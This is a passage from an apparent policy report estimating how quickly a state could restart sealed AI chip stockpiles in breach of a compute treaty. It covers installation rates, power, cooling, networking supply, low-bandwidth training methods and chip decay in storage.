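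Technicians then fix the racks in place and connect each one to power, coolant and the network. Each chip in an H100 cluster commonly has its own network port, so a million H100s need about a million cables, not counting those between switches. This work will go much faster if the owner labelled the cables and kept the plans. It also requires enough switches and optical parts, which the state may no longer have.

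Meanwhile, electricians test the transformers, switchgear and batteries, and power up the hall section by section. Newer AI racks also need liquid cooling. Coolant flows through metal plates on top of the chips and passes its heat to a second loop of water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. After a long shutdown, engineers have to flush the pipes, refill them, let out trapped air and pressure-test them for leaks. Until they finish, they can't run the chips at full power.

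Once a rack has power and cooling, engineers switch it on and check its firmware, the low-level software built into servers, network cards and switches. The firmware versions on these parts must be compatible. Engineers can automate most updates, and may not need any if the owner left compatible versions installed.

The next step is burn-in testing, which runs the chips at full load for hours or days so that weak parts fail before training starts. Technicians can replace the failed parts or leave those machines out of the cluster. A state that lost 5% of the reference stock this way would still have 950,000 H100-equivalents, so it wouldn't have to wait for spares. Years in storage may cause further failures.

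The cluster also needs a scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, and storage for the training data and saved copies of the model. A trillion-parameter model, saved with everything needed to resume training, takes up roughly 16 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can copy in about 20 minutes (own calculation, at 16 bytes per parameter). The time needed to get old code running well again is less predictable, particularly if the people who wrote it have left. A state that had deleted its models would have to train from the beginning, which adds computing time but doesn't delay the cluster's restart.

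A recent deal roughly shows how long a change of software takes. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis sites. The Decoder reported that Anthropic expected to have the site's more than 220,000 GPUs online within a month. According to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes, capacity would ramp up over May and June. So a newcomer planned on one to two months to put a running cluster to use. Anthropic seems to have wanted the chips at least partly for serving customers, which usually requires less of the network than training does, and commercial reasons may explain some of the ramp-up time. A state returning to its own cluster would start with software that had already worked there.

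Much of this work can happen at the same time. Programmers can test their code on a few permitted machines before anyone breaks a seal, and truck drivers, electricians and pipefitters don't need to wait for each other. But each rack needs power and cooling before anyone can switch it on, and it has to pass its tests before it joins a training run. The slowest physical job therefore determines the total time. If the racks never moved, that job is probably the cooling and testing. If they did move, it is installing so many machines, and if the hall has no electricity, it is getting power.

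### How fast companies have built clusters

Colossus 1 was built in a disused Electrolux factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated history based partly on satellite images, reports that construction began with a new road on 24 April 2024. The site had 25,000 H100s by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September, 131 days after construction began. Elon Musk put the total at 122 days (Fortune, 2024).

Nvidia said in an announcement carried by TechPowerUp that training began 19 days after the first rack reached the data center floor. This figure is more useful for estimating a restart, as it excludes construction time. Not all 100,000 chips were necessarily training by then, however, and Nvidia had an interest in making its customer look fast.

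xAI had advantages that a state in breach of a treaty might lack. It had Nvidia's help and machines fresh from the factory. As Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, point out, it also used mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits, which they don't expect to be typical of other sites. A government could waive its own permits, of course.

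xAI has said that it doubled the cluster in roughly 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Epoch AI dates the doubling to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000 chips, when the company reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. Both figures could be right if xAI installed the chips in three months and then needed longer to get them training together.

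Colossus 2 also began with an existing building. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in March 2025, and then a former power plant just across the state line in Mississippi. By 22 August it had 119 chillers on site, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. xAI reached that point in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had taken 15. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first working cluster, with about 110,000 GB200 chips, to 19 October, 233 days after crews began clearing land.

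xAI brought the next cluster's 110,000 chips online in 64 days, according to the *S-1/A*, a stock market listing filing by SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. The first cluster took 233 days, including site preparation, so the difference suggests how much time a state could save by keeping its halls ready.

The plan for Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt in 12 months slipped. Musk announced in January 2026 that the site had reached it, but Epoch AI's researchers could see only enough cooling for 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site probably passed a gigawatt between 13 and 15.5 months after land clearing began. We calculated this range from Epoch AI's dates and the ratio in its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), where a whole site draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment.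 By mid-June 2026 Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the New Carlisle site has and slightly more than the reference stock.

Most other builders have taken longer. Across the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, including those still under construction, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Using Epoch AI's data on 20 American sites, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that the first phase took an average of 13 months at sites that relied mainly on their own generators and 25 months at sites that relied on the grid. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months for future projects, partly because grid queues are getting longer.

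For chips in a warehouse, the rate of installation matters more than the length of the whole project. The table shows how fast xAI added computing power in three periods, and how long the reference stock would take to install at the same rate (own calculation). The dates are approximate, so the rates are too.

| Period | H100-equivalents added | Days | Added per day | Days to install a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
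| Colossus 1, August to September 2024 | 75,000 | 22 | 3,400 | 293 |
| Colossus 2, second cluster | 278,000 | 64 | 4,300 | 230 |
| Colossus 2, April to June 2026 | 556,000 | 70 | 7,900 | 126 |

The improvement comes from better chips. One GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and xAI installed no more chips per day in 2026 than in 2024. A state with a warehouse full of old H100s would have to install many more machines to get the same computing power. But it would have all of them from the first day, while a company often has to wait for deliveries. It could also put several crews to work in separate halls.

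### Power and cooling

At Colossus 1's power per chip, a million H100s would need about 1.4 gigawatts for the computers and 1.8 gigawatts for the whole site. Matching their computing power with the newer chips in Colossus 2 would take about 0.85 gigawatts for the computers and 1.1 gigawatts for the whole site (own calculation).

Companies already have chips they can't use for lack of power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reported. He lacked "warm shells", meaning empty data centre buildings ready for hardware. In August 2026 a shortage of powered space was still limiting Microsoft's use of new chips, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*.

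A data centre cannot run without electricity, which can take years to secure. *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) describes two data centres in Santa Clara, California, each planned for 48 megawatts. Digital Realty applied to build one in 2019, and six years later it was still an empty shell. The city's utility was upgrading its system and expected to finish in 2028. A Digital Realty spokesman said a three-year wait for power was normal in most of the United States. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia's data centres, expected some large sites to wait as long as seven years.

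Those waits come partly from rules and competition with other customers. A government in a hurry could move its project to the front of the queue, or cut off a few factories and take their electricity. It would still need power lines, a substation and large transformers to step down the voltage. Manufacturers build these transformers to order, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues list equipment shortages among the obstacles to data centres. Connecting a new substation can also take months. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that a third substation at Colossus 1 looked complete but didn't seem to be connected to the building. Its first entry to mention cables in place is from February 2026.

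On-site turbines avoid most of this. At the old power plant in Mississippi, xAI had seven 35-megawatt gas turbines running by September 2025, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. It rented them from a company with a total fleet of about 600 megawatts. The reference stock would need 30 to 50 turbines of 35 megawatts each (own calculation), so a state would have to find two or three such fleets, plus the gas to run them. Training also makes a site's power draw swing as thousands of chips compute and pause together. Batteries can smooth these swings, and xAI had a large battery facility connected before the first cluster at Colossus 2 started.

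Cooling equipment is easier to buy than a grid connection, but the quantities are large. Colossus 2 had 121 chillers for its first 200 megawatts. At that ratio, the reference stock would need about 500 to 850 chillers (own calculation). Changes to a cooling system can also take working chips out of use. In September 2025, xAI removed some chillers at Colossus 1 while adding cooling towers, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's usable computing power from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000. The estimate recovered about seven weeks later.

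### A schedule for the reference stock

The next table gives low and high estimates of restart time for each way of storing the chips. All the figures are this report's own calculations or judgements. They assume that the state still has a powered and cooled hall, that its network equipment is intact, and that few chips have failed in storage. The first results column covers the first 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the second covers the whole stock.

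| How the state stored the chips | First 100,000 training | Whole stock training |
|---|---|---|
| Racks switched off in place | 1 to 6 weeks | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| Whole racks or servers in a warehouse | 4 weeks to 3 months | 2 to 11 months |
| Accelerator boards taken out and stored apart | 4 weeks to 3.5 months | 3 to 14 months |

For racks left in place, the low estimate starts from Nvidia's figure of 19 days, which included installing xAI's racks. A state whose racks never moved could skip that step. It could plausibly have the first block running in one week if staff have rehearsed and someone has maintained the pipes and pumps. The other blocks could follow within two more weeks, since different teams can test them at the same time. The high estimate allows for leaks, mismatched firmware and a software delay like the one- to two-month delay in Anthropic's plan. These figures are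 the least certain in the table because no builder has published how long this part of the work takes on its own.

For a warehouse, the low estimate for the first block is Nvidia's 19 days plus a week for trucking. The low estimate for the whole stock, which requires newer chips, is 42 days for three crews each working at xAI's fastest rate, plus two weeks for start-up. The high estimate for the first block is the 64 days xAI's second cluster took, plus a month for faults. For the whole stock, it is the 293 days one crew would need to install old H100s at the 2024 rate, plus another month for faults.

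If inspectors had the boards removed, technicians would have to reinstall them in 125,000 servers. Newer racks would have about 100,000 removable trays, so the job would be about as big. With 1,000 technicians working ten-hour days, reinstalling the boards would add 25 days to the total if each server takes two hours of labour and 100 days if it takes eight. Both labour figures are guesses. If the servers were also missing, the state would have to build or buy new ones, and the restart could take much longer than the table shows.

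Taking the boards out hardly delays the first 100,000 chips, because that workforce can refit 12,500 servers in three to ten days. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about seven hours (own calculation). So if the state keeps a powered hall, no form of storage delays a breach of that limit by more than a few months, and the delay could be as short as a week. Storage is a bigger obstacle to a run on the scale of Grok 4, which would take the first 100,000 chips about five months. A state in a hurry would want the rest of its stock for such a run, and the table's estimates for bringing it into use go up to 14 months.

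### If the power equipment or the building goes too

An agreement could also have inspectors remove the transformers, turbines and chillers, or require the owner to convert the site to another use. The table shows how this would affect restart time for chips stored in a warehouse, based on commercial projects (own calculation).

| What the state still has | First 100,000 training | Whole stock training |
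|---|---|---|
| Hall with power and cooling | 4 weeks to 3 months | 2 to 11 months |
| Building without power or cooling equipment | 4 to 25 months | 15 months to 3.6 years |
| Bare land | 13 to 30 months | 26 months to 3.6 years |

For a builder starting with only a building, the low estimates are the times xAI achieved at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The high estimates are the average wait for a site on the American grid and the time for the slowest gigawatt site in Epoch AI's 2025 data. For a builder starting with bare land, the low estimates come from OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where the first phase had power after 13 months. Abilene is due to reach a million H100-equivalents in November 2026, about 13 months after its first buildings started up, according to Epoch AI's list of large sites.

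Removing the power equipment therefore adds at least three months to the time needed to get the first block working, and probably more than a year for the whole stock. That is a longer delay than taking the boards out of the servers causes. It would also cost less than destroying the chips, since Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which about $30 billion is computing hardware.

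A milder option is to let the owner fill the hall with ordinary web servers. The hall would keep its power connection, but the state would have to evict the tenants and refit the hall for AI racks. The tenants would object, although this might not deter a government that had just broken a treaty. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from finishing a data centre's roof to starting it up, to allow for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Five months is a reasonable guess for a converted hall too.

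None of this works if the state has spare power elsewhere. Northern Virginia alone has 9.9 gigawatts of operating data centres, according to Bavto (2026). With newer chips, the reference stock would need about a ninth of that. Most of those halls probably couldn't cool the densest racks without new pipes, but a state could spread older, air-cooled servers across several of them. Bavto also quotes Musk as wanting far more power, cooling and electrical equipment than GPUs, since the chips are the expensive part. If other companies do the same, more empty halls will be ready for stored chips. Inspectors would have to track powered halls as well as chips, because otherwise a state could prepare a restart without breaking any rule.

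Slower restarts also affect states that comply with an agreement. Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving. He wants members to have time to stay ahead if an outsider buys chips and starts building. If the outsider needs 12 months and a member gives notice at once, the member has eight months to restart after leaving. That would be plenty of time for racks switched off in place, but too little for almost any site that had lost its power equipment. If the outsider matched xAI's four months, even a member with its racks in place would restart too late to stay ahead.

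### What a trial restart would need to measure

The high estimates above are up to six times the low ones, even with a powered hall. A trial could narrow this range a good deal. The parties could seal a few thousand chips in each of the three ways, wait, and then time the restart from when someone breaks the seals.

The most useful number would be the hours of labour per rack or server, because it largely determines how long a warehouse restart takes and nobody outside the industry knows it. Testers should also record how long each cooling loop takes to fill and pass its pressure test, how many machines start at the first attempt, and how many fail during burn-in. Then they should run a training job and note when it reaches, say, 90% of the speed the same machines managed before storage. They should also count how often the job stops, because a cluster that crashes every hour can't be considered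 restarted.

A small trial alone can't show how often a large cluster would be interrupted. One fault can stop an entire training job, so a job using a hundred times as many chips will usually be interrupted far more often. Testing with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips would show how quickly the problems grow, but any estimate for a million chips would still be a guess.

The test job wouldn't need to produce a useful model, so testers could train on random data, which exercises the hardware in much the same way but teaches the model nothing. Ten thousand H100s would cross the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft in about 42 minutes (own calculation, at 40% utilisation), so testers would need an exemption or a very short run.

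A government that wants to keep its chips has a reason to work slowly in a trial, because a slow restart makes its storage look safer. Inspectors should therefore bring their own crew, let it practise, and use its fastest time. That would be closer to the IAEA's assumption that a state has already made every preparation it can. The practice would also help anyone planning a real restart, so the parties might prefer to hold the trial in a third country with technicians who don't work for either side.

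## Whether the supply of networking equipment sets the pace

The restart times above assume that the state still has its network equipment. Without switches and cables, a hall full of working chips is just a set of unconnected servers. An agreement could therefore add delay by sealing the chips and destroying the network equipment. The length of that delay would depend on how quickly the state could replace the equipment and how well it could train without it.

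### Why chips have to wait for each other

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) explains that developers usually train a large model in a single data centre because the chips have to combine their results into one update to the model at every training step.

Ordinary training over home internet connections would be impractically slow. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and sending one update would take about eight days at an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Training needs about 235,000 updates, so the run would last 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

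If a model is too big for one machine, the chips also have to send intermediate results from each group of layers to the next. In an example from Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet, one pass through the model takes about three minutes at 100 megabits a second and 180 milliseconds over InfiniBand, a fast network for supercomputers and AI clusters. Training requires hundreds of thousands of these passes.

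Chips in the same server or rack exchange data over much faster links than chips in different racks. Nvidia's short-range connection, NVLink, joins eight H100s in a server or 72 newer chips in a rack, and gives each H100 about nine times the bandwidth of its network port. Developers therefore try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside a rack. Data travels between racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet, the standard that ordinary data centres also use.

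Copper cables work only over a few metres at these speeds, so most links between racks use optical fibre. Each end of a fibre needs a transceiver, a small plug-in part that converts electrical signals into light and back. Transceivers contain lasers, which are currently in short supply.

### Counting the parts

AI clusters commonly use a fat tree, a layout in which layers of switches connect every chip to every other at full speed. The table's figures are based on the assumption that each chip has one 400-gigabit port, as H100s usually do, and that each switch has 64 such ports (own calculation).

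| Layers of switches | Most chips in one network | Switches per 1,000 chips | Cables per 1,000 chips | Switches for a million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 47 | 2,000 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 78 | 3,000 | 78,000 |
| 4 | 2.1 million | 109 | 4,000 | 109,000 |

An 800-gigabit transceiver can serve two of these ports, and each cable connects two ports, so a fully optical network needs about one transceiver per cable. Such a network for the reference stock would need two to four million transceivers. The owner could reduce that number by up to a million by using copper cables between servers and nearby switches. With two layers of switches, the stock would form about 490 separate networks. With three layers it would form 16, and with four layers a single network.

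Real clusters often have fewer links in the upper layers, which lowers these counts. A stock of 400,000 GB300s would need about 2.4 million transceivers for three layers, because each chip's port is twice as fast. The racks would also contain about 50,000 NVLink switch trays, at nine per rack (own calculation).

### Who makes them, and how fast

Connecting a million H100s would take only a small part of the world's output of transceivers. TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) put shipments of transceivers of 800 gigabits and above at 24 million in 2025, and forecast nearly 63 million for 2026. At the 2026 rate, factories would make the three million transceivers needed for a three-layer network of that size in about two and a half weeks (own calculation). Yole Group's *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints* forecasts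 shipments of about 150 million in 2026 and 2027.

But other customers have already claimed much of this output. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had reserved capacity at the main makers of one important type of laser, which pushed lead times beyond 2027. Suppliers have since expanded, and TrendForce's *AI Data Center Expansion to Drive Combined Monthly Capacity of EML* (2026) forecasts that capacity for the two main laser types will double in 2026, to about 50.7 million a month. If each transceiver needs eight lasers, three million transceivers would use about two weeks of that capacity (own calculation).

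The shortage has continued all the same. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* puts demand for fast data centre optics roughly 30% above supply. In July 2026 the chief executive of Lumentum, a large American laser maker, gave a similar figure for the company's shortfall, according to *The Laser Ceiling*, a finance newsletter by nexusfinance. The gap had widened even though Lumentum had doubled its laser shipments in a year. More assembly lines wouldn't solve the problem. Yole Group thinks the harder task is getting many tiny optical and electronic components through testing in huge volumes.

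These figures come from a boom that a treaty would probably end. If governments sealed their surplus chips, orders for new clusters would collapse, and parts that are scarce today could become easy to find. Some factories might then close, so a state that broke out years later could face a shortage again.

Neither the United States nor China makes everything it would need. Compound Semiconductor's *AI optical transceiver market to reach $26b in 2026* lists the American firms Coherent, Lumentum and Applied Optoelectronics among the companies expanding, along with two Taiwanese laser makers. Chinese companies such as Innolight and Eoptolink are among the biggest manufacturers of finished transceivers and sell many of them to American customers. These Chinese companies have relied on American and Japanese suppliers for many of the fastest lasers, and on American firms for signal-processing chips.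 A complete break in trade would therefore hurt the United States mainly in assembly and China mainly in components.

The United States has a clearer lead in switches. Nvidia and Broadcom design the chips in the fastest switches and TSMC makes them, so a treaty that closed TSMC's advanced factories would also stop the supply of new switches. China's Huawei builds its own switches and optical equipment, but its large AI systems use optical links where Nvidia uses copper, so they need several times as many transceivers per chip. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. China can evidently equip a site of that size, but equipping the reference stock would be a much bigger job.

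### Sealing the chips and destroying the network

Under this arrangement, inspectors would put the chips in sealed storage and destroy the switches, transceivers and cables. Alternatively, the parties could ship this equipment to a third country, which would return it only if they all agreed. A state that had complied with the treaty could then restart sooner after it ended, but the parties would have to rely on the third country to refuse a powerful neighbour.

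Destroying transceivers costs much less than destroying chips. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a market value that implies about $400 per transceiver if it covers the same 63 million units. At that price, three million would cost around $1.2 billion, about a twentieth of the price of a million H100s (own calculation). The switches would add to this cost.

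The delay depends on how much of the world's transceiver output the state can get. The table assumes that each H100 needs three transceivers and that manufacturers make 63 million a year (own calculation).

| Share of world output the state can get | Time to supply 100,000 H100s | Time to supply a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 days | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 2.5 weeks | 6 months |
| 1% | 6 months | 5 years |

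Stockpiled chips need 2 to 11 months to return to use, and technicians can install racks while networking parts arrive, so not all of the wait for those parts is extra. A state with a tenth of the world's output of networking equipment would lose about four months at most, and one with half would lose almost nothing. Destroying the network adds years only if an embargo works very well.

Even then, the state might have stockpiled transceivers years before a breakout by ordering extra for its cloud companies. Ordinary data centres buy transceivers in bulk, and inspectors would struggle to account for millions of devices small enough to hold in one hand. Switches are bigger and less numerous, so they are easier to count.

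The state could also use slower equipment. Suppose it trains a trillion-parameter model on 100,000 H100s, with 1,000 chips sharing each copy of the model, and each step processes 63 million tokens (fragments of words), the batch size Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3. Each step's computing takes about ten seconds, and each chip then sends about four gigabytes to combine its results with the other copies. That takes less than a tenth of a second at 400 gigabits a second, a third of a second at 100 gigabits, and about three seconds at 10 gigabits (own calculation, at 40% utilisation).

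Ordinary data centres have plenty of 100-gigabit equipment. The calculation leaves out the traffic within each copy, which can be heavier, so the real slowdown would be worse. But it would probably be tens of percent, which a state in a hurry might accept. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes work on a model of about this size on shared European machines, where people had thought such training unfeasible, partly because of network bottlenecks.

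A treaty could hardly ban ordinary switches, since the internet runs on them. The NVLink switch trays in newer racks are a better target. They have no use outside AI, Nvidia is the only supplier, and 50,000 trays are much easier to count than millions of transceivers. Without the trays, the chips in a rack would have to communicate through their much slower network ports. Targeting the switches would work less well for H100s, because their NVLink switches sit on the same board as the chips.

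### Training with slow links

The best reason to doubt that destroying the network would work is that developers have learned to train with much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model. Each group trains alone for many steps, then sends the others the total change in its copy. Epoch AI reports that groups can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. Later versions also compress the updates and send them in pieces while training continues.

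Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 90% of the time while training a five-billion-parameter model. In one set-up, standard training needed 104 gigabits a second, their method needed 1.7, and a version with compressed updates needed 0.43. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across several regions of the United States. Douillard (2026) says in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, that the links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits a second and that standard methods would have taken more than 20 times as long.

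Smaller companies have trained bigger models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training on up to 20 groups of eight Nvidia B200 chips, whose owners could join or leave at will. The groups trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, with the updates compressed more than 146-fold. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes splitting a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages across five data centres, using 48 older A100 chips, three per stage. Compression cut the data passed between stages from 141 megabytes to 2.2.

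Two other tests help show the drawbacks of training over slow links. 0G, a company that works on decentralised AI, reports that a 107-billion-parameter test over a simulated slow link ran 357 times faster than standard training, but the model's loss, a measure of its error, was 7.7% higher. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), chips training a small model over a very slow link spent only 1% of their time computing with the standard method and 36% with DiLoCo.

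| Run | Parameters | Link speed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | 110 megabits a second up, 500 down | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Douillard and colleagues | 12 billion | 2 to 5 gigabits a second | About as fast as in one data centre |
| Cruz | 100 billion | About 0.9 gigabits a second up, 1.3 down | 65% of data centre speed while training |
| 0G | 107 billion | 1 gigabit a second, simulated | 7.7% higher loss |
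| *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* | 1.5 billion | 100 megabits a second | Computing 36% of the time |

The training runs for the two largest models were only short demonstrations. Orion-100B's stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, and the 0G test lasted 4,000 steps. Orion spent about 18% of its time synchronising, so its overall speed was probably nearer 53% of a data centre's (own calculation).

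Of these runs, Covenant-72B matters most for a treaty because its developers finished it. It used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft, on an average of about 135 chips over roughly 80 days (own calculation from its model size, batch size and timings). The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B is therefore far from the frontier, but the run suggests that a state could cross the limit with a few hundred chips over ordinary internet connections. Destroying the network would do very little to enforce that limit. Counting chips would do more, since each group of eight B200s is equivalent to about 18 H100s, just over the 16 that the draft allows outside declared facilities (own calculation).

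A training run on the scale of Grok 4 is harder, because quality falls as the number of groups grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Simple extrapolation gives a factor of six for 10,000 groups.

By the same rule, splitting the reference stock into 16 networks with three layers of switches would slow training by a factor of about 1.7, and splitting it into 490 networks with two layers would slow it by a factor of 3.3. A run equivalent to Grok 4's would then take about 25 or 49 days of computing instead of 15 (own calculation). Each network would have enough memory to train a trillion-parameter model, which takes at least 200 H100s. So a state could do without the upper layers of a four-layer network, along with half the network's transceivers, and lose only about a month.

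That extrapolation goes far beyond anything people have tried. Douillard and colleagues found that training across eight groups matched standard training for models of up to nine billion parameters, which suggests that the penalty may be smaller than Epoch AI's rule implies. But the penalty could be much larger with hundreds of groups and a model a hundred times the size.

The method would also suit a state with old or mixed hardware. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Even when standard training could continue without the failed machines, it did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for their method. In another test, they combined two generations of Google's chips in one run without losing quality.

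Opinion on training over slow links has changed quickly. In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reported one researcher's view that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible, though it might be possible across several small data centres. By December, Epoch AI thought frontier training over the internet was probably feasible. It mainly doubted that scattered volunteers could gather enough chips, since their largest runs had used about a thousand times less compute than Grok 4. That doubt wouldn't apply to a state with a million chips in storage.

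### What chips can do without a network between servers

Running an existing model takes far less communication between chips than training one. NVIDIA (2026) has published a guide to running frontier-class models on eight of its DGX Spark machines, each small enough to fit on a desk. Fast links still help when many people use a large model, and Epoch AI's new index of hardware for running models accounts for this communication. But a single server or rack can provide most of those links.

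Part of training also works this way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and developers adjust it based on how well each attempt went. Servers can generate the attempts separately, using a version of the model that is a few updates old. For the model INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 groups of machines over the internet. Epoch AI reports that the groups generating attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the model. A state that broke the seals could start on this work, and on small experiments that fit in one server, while it waited for switches and cables.

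The same fact means some chips could stay in service. Inspectors could remove the network between servers but let the owner keep running approved models, so the chips would still have some economic use. They would then have to make sure that nobody reconnected the servers, even through ordinary internet links. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests another approach, in which devices on the network would intercept data passing between chips and check it against the owner's declarations. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware, and nobody has yet shown that the devices could withstand a state's attempts to fool them.

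## What years in storage do to the chips

The restart times also depend on few chips having failed in storage. A sealed chip can decay physically, or it can become obsolete while still working. On the evidence so far, decay would probably delay a state less than reinstalling the machines would. Obsolescence matters only if someone keeps making better chips.

### How hardware decays without power

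Heat and current cause most of the wear on a chip, so a switched-off chip ages slowly. Some kinds of wear continue in storage, and several involve moisture. The plastic package around a chip absorbs water from the air. If someone then heats the chip quickly to solder it to a board, the water turns to steam and can crack the package. Stored accelerators are already on their boards, so this is a danger mainly during repairs.

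Water can also corrode the metal inside the chips, but only if two different metals are in contact and loose ions such as chlorine are present, according to *Commercial Plastic Encapsulated Microcircuits for Naval Aviation Applications* (Casasnovas and White, 1997). Modern packaging plastics contain very few of these ions. The paper also describes brittle compounds that form where gold wires meet aluminium pads, but serious damage begins only after about 10,000 hours at 150°C.

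Large accelerators rely on thousands of tiny solder joints instead of gold wires. Solder becomes more brittle with age, though only slowly at room temperature. Parts plated with tin can also grow metal hairs, called whiskers, that sometimes bridge two contacts and cause a short circuit.

The parts around the chips are often less durable. Many power supplies contain electrolytic capacitors, whose insulating layer deteriorates during years without voltage. They may then fail when switched on, although technicians can often restore them by raising the voltage slowly. Flash memory stores data as trapped electric charge, which leaks away, so a heavily used drive may lose files after months without power. The flash chips that hold firmware usually last much longer. The coin batteries that maintain a server's clock and settings go flat after several years, and a data centre's backup batteries can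 be ruined if nobody recharges them.

In liquid-cooled machines, leftover coolant can corrode metal, grow microbes and leave residue in the narrow channels above the chips. The owner can avoid most of this by draining and drying the pipes before sealing the machines.

Most of these faults are cheap to fix, but they tend to affect every machine at about the same age. A state that hadn't ordered 125,000 replacement coin batteries in advance could have trouble starting its whole stock at once.

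### Tests of old chips

The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes standards for storing chips for more than 12 months. IEC (2017) covers how chips deteriorate in storage and how to test for it, and IEC (2018) covers good practice for storing finished devices.

The chipmaker Texas Instruments examined 20 types of device that had spent two to 17 years in a warehouse without close climate control. *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage* (Madsen, 2008) reports no fault that would make them unreliable. The packing was less durable than the chips. Standard moisture-proof bags worked for 32 months, and special ones for more than five years.

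The company later tested 56 batches that were 10 to 21 years old, stored below 30°C and 80% humidity. *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, by Smith, Lange and colleagues, lists soldering tests on 483 chips, none of which failed. The true failure rate is therefore probably below 0.6% (own calculation, at 95% confidence). But these tests checked whether the chips could still be soldered to a board, which hardly matters for an accelerator that is already on one.

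Casasnovas and White tested whether old chips still worked. The US Navy wanted to know because the electronics in its F/A-18 aircraft spend about 91% of their lives switched off. The researchers collected 92 chips, up to 28 years old and averaging about 16, from far from ideal storage conditions. Only two had corroded, both of them 28 years old. In electrical tests, 53 chips passed and 17 failed, and the researchers had no suitable test for the other 22. Nine of the 17 failures had wires crossing too close together, which is a manufacturing flaw, and nobody knew whether the other eight had ever worked. One 16-year-old chip failed at first but passed after 24 hours in an oven at 125°C, presumably because it had dried out.

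A stored accelerator is a whole board, so tests of assembled boards are more relevant than tests of chips alone. *Reliability assessment of electronic components exposed to long-term non-operating conditions* (McCluskey, Hakim and colleagues, 1998) reviewed five studies of chips and assemblies stored around the world for up to 28 years. The ordinary commercial chips survived, but some boards had degraded.

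All these chips were far simpler than an accelerator. The ones that Texas Instruments tested had between 3 and 104 pins. An H100's processor has 80 billion transistors and shares a package with several stacks of thin memory chips. The materials in this package expand by different amounts as they warm up, which strains the joints between them when someone restarts the machine. There seem to be no published tests of such packages after years in storage. The H100 only came out in 2022, so none is close to ten years old.

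Chipmakers run tests that speed up ageing with heat and humidity, but the tests are small. In one test listed in AMD's *Device Reliability Report* (2022), three batches of 25 chips spend 1,000 hours at 85°C and 85% humidity, and the design passes if none fails. A test of that size would miss a fault affecting 1% of chips almost half the time (own calculation).

### How often chips fail in use

Failure rates in working clusters are a starting point for estimating failures in storage. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Meta's Llama 3 run, which the company described in 2024, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers (own calculation), so reliability seems to have improved.

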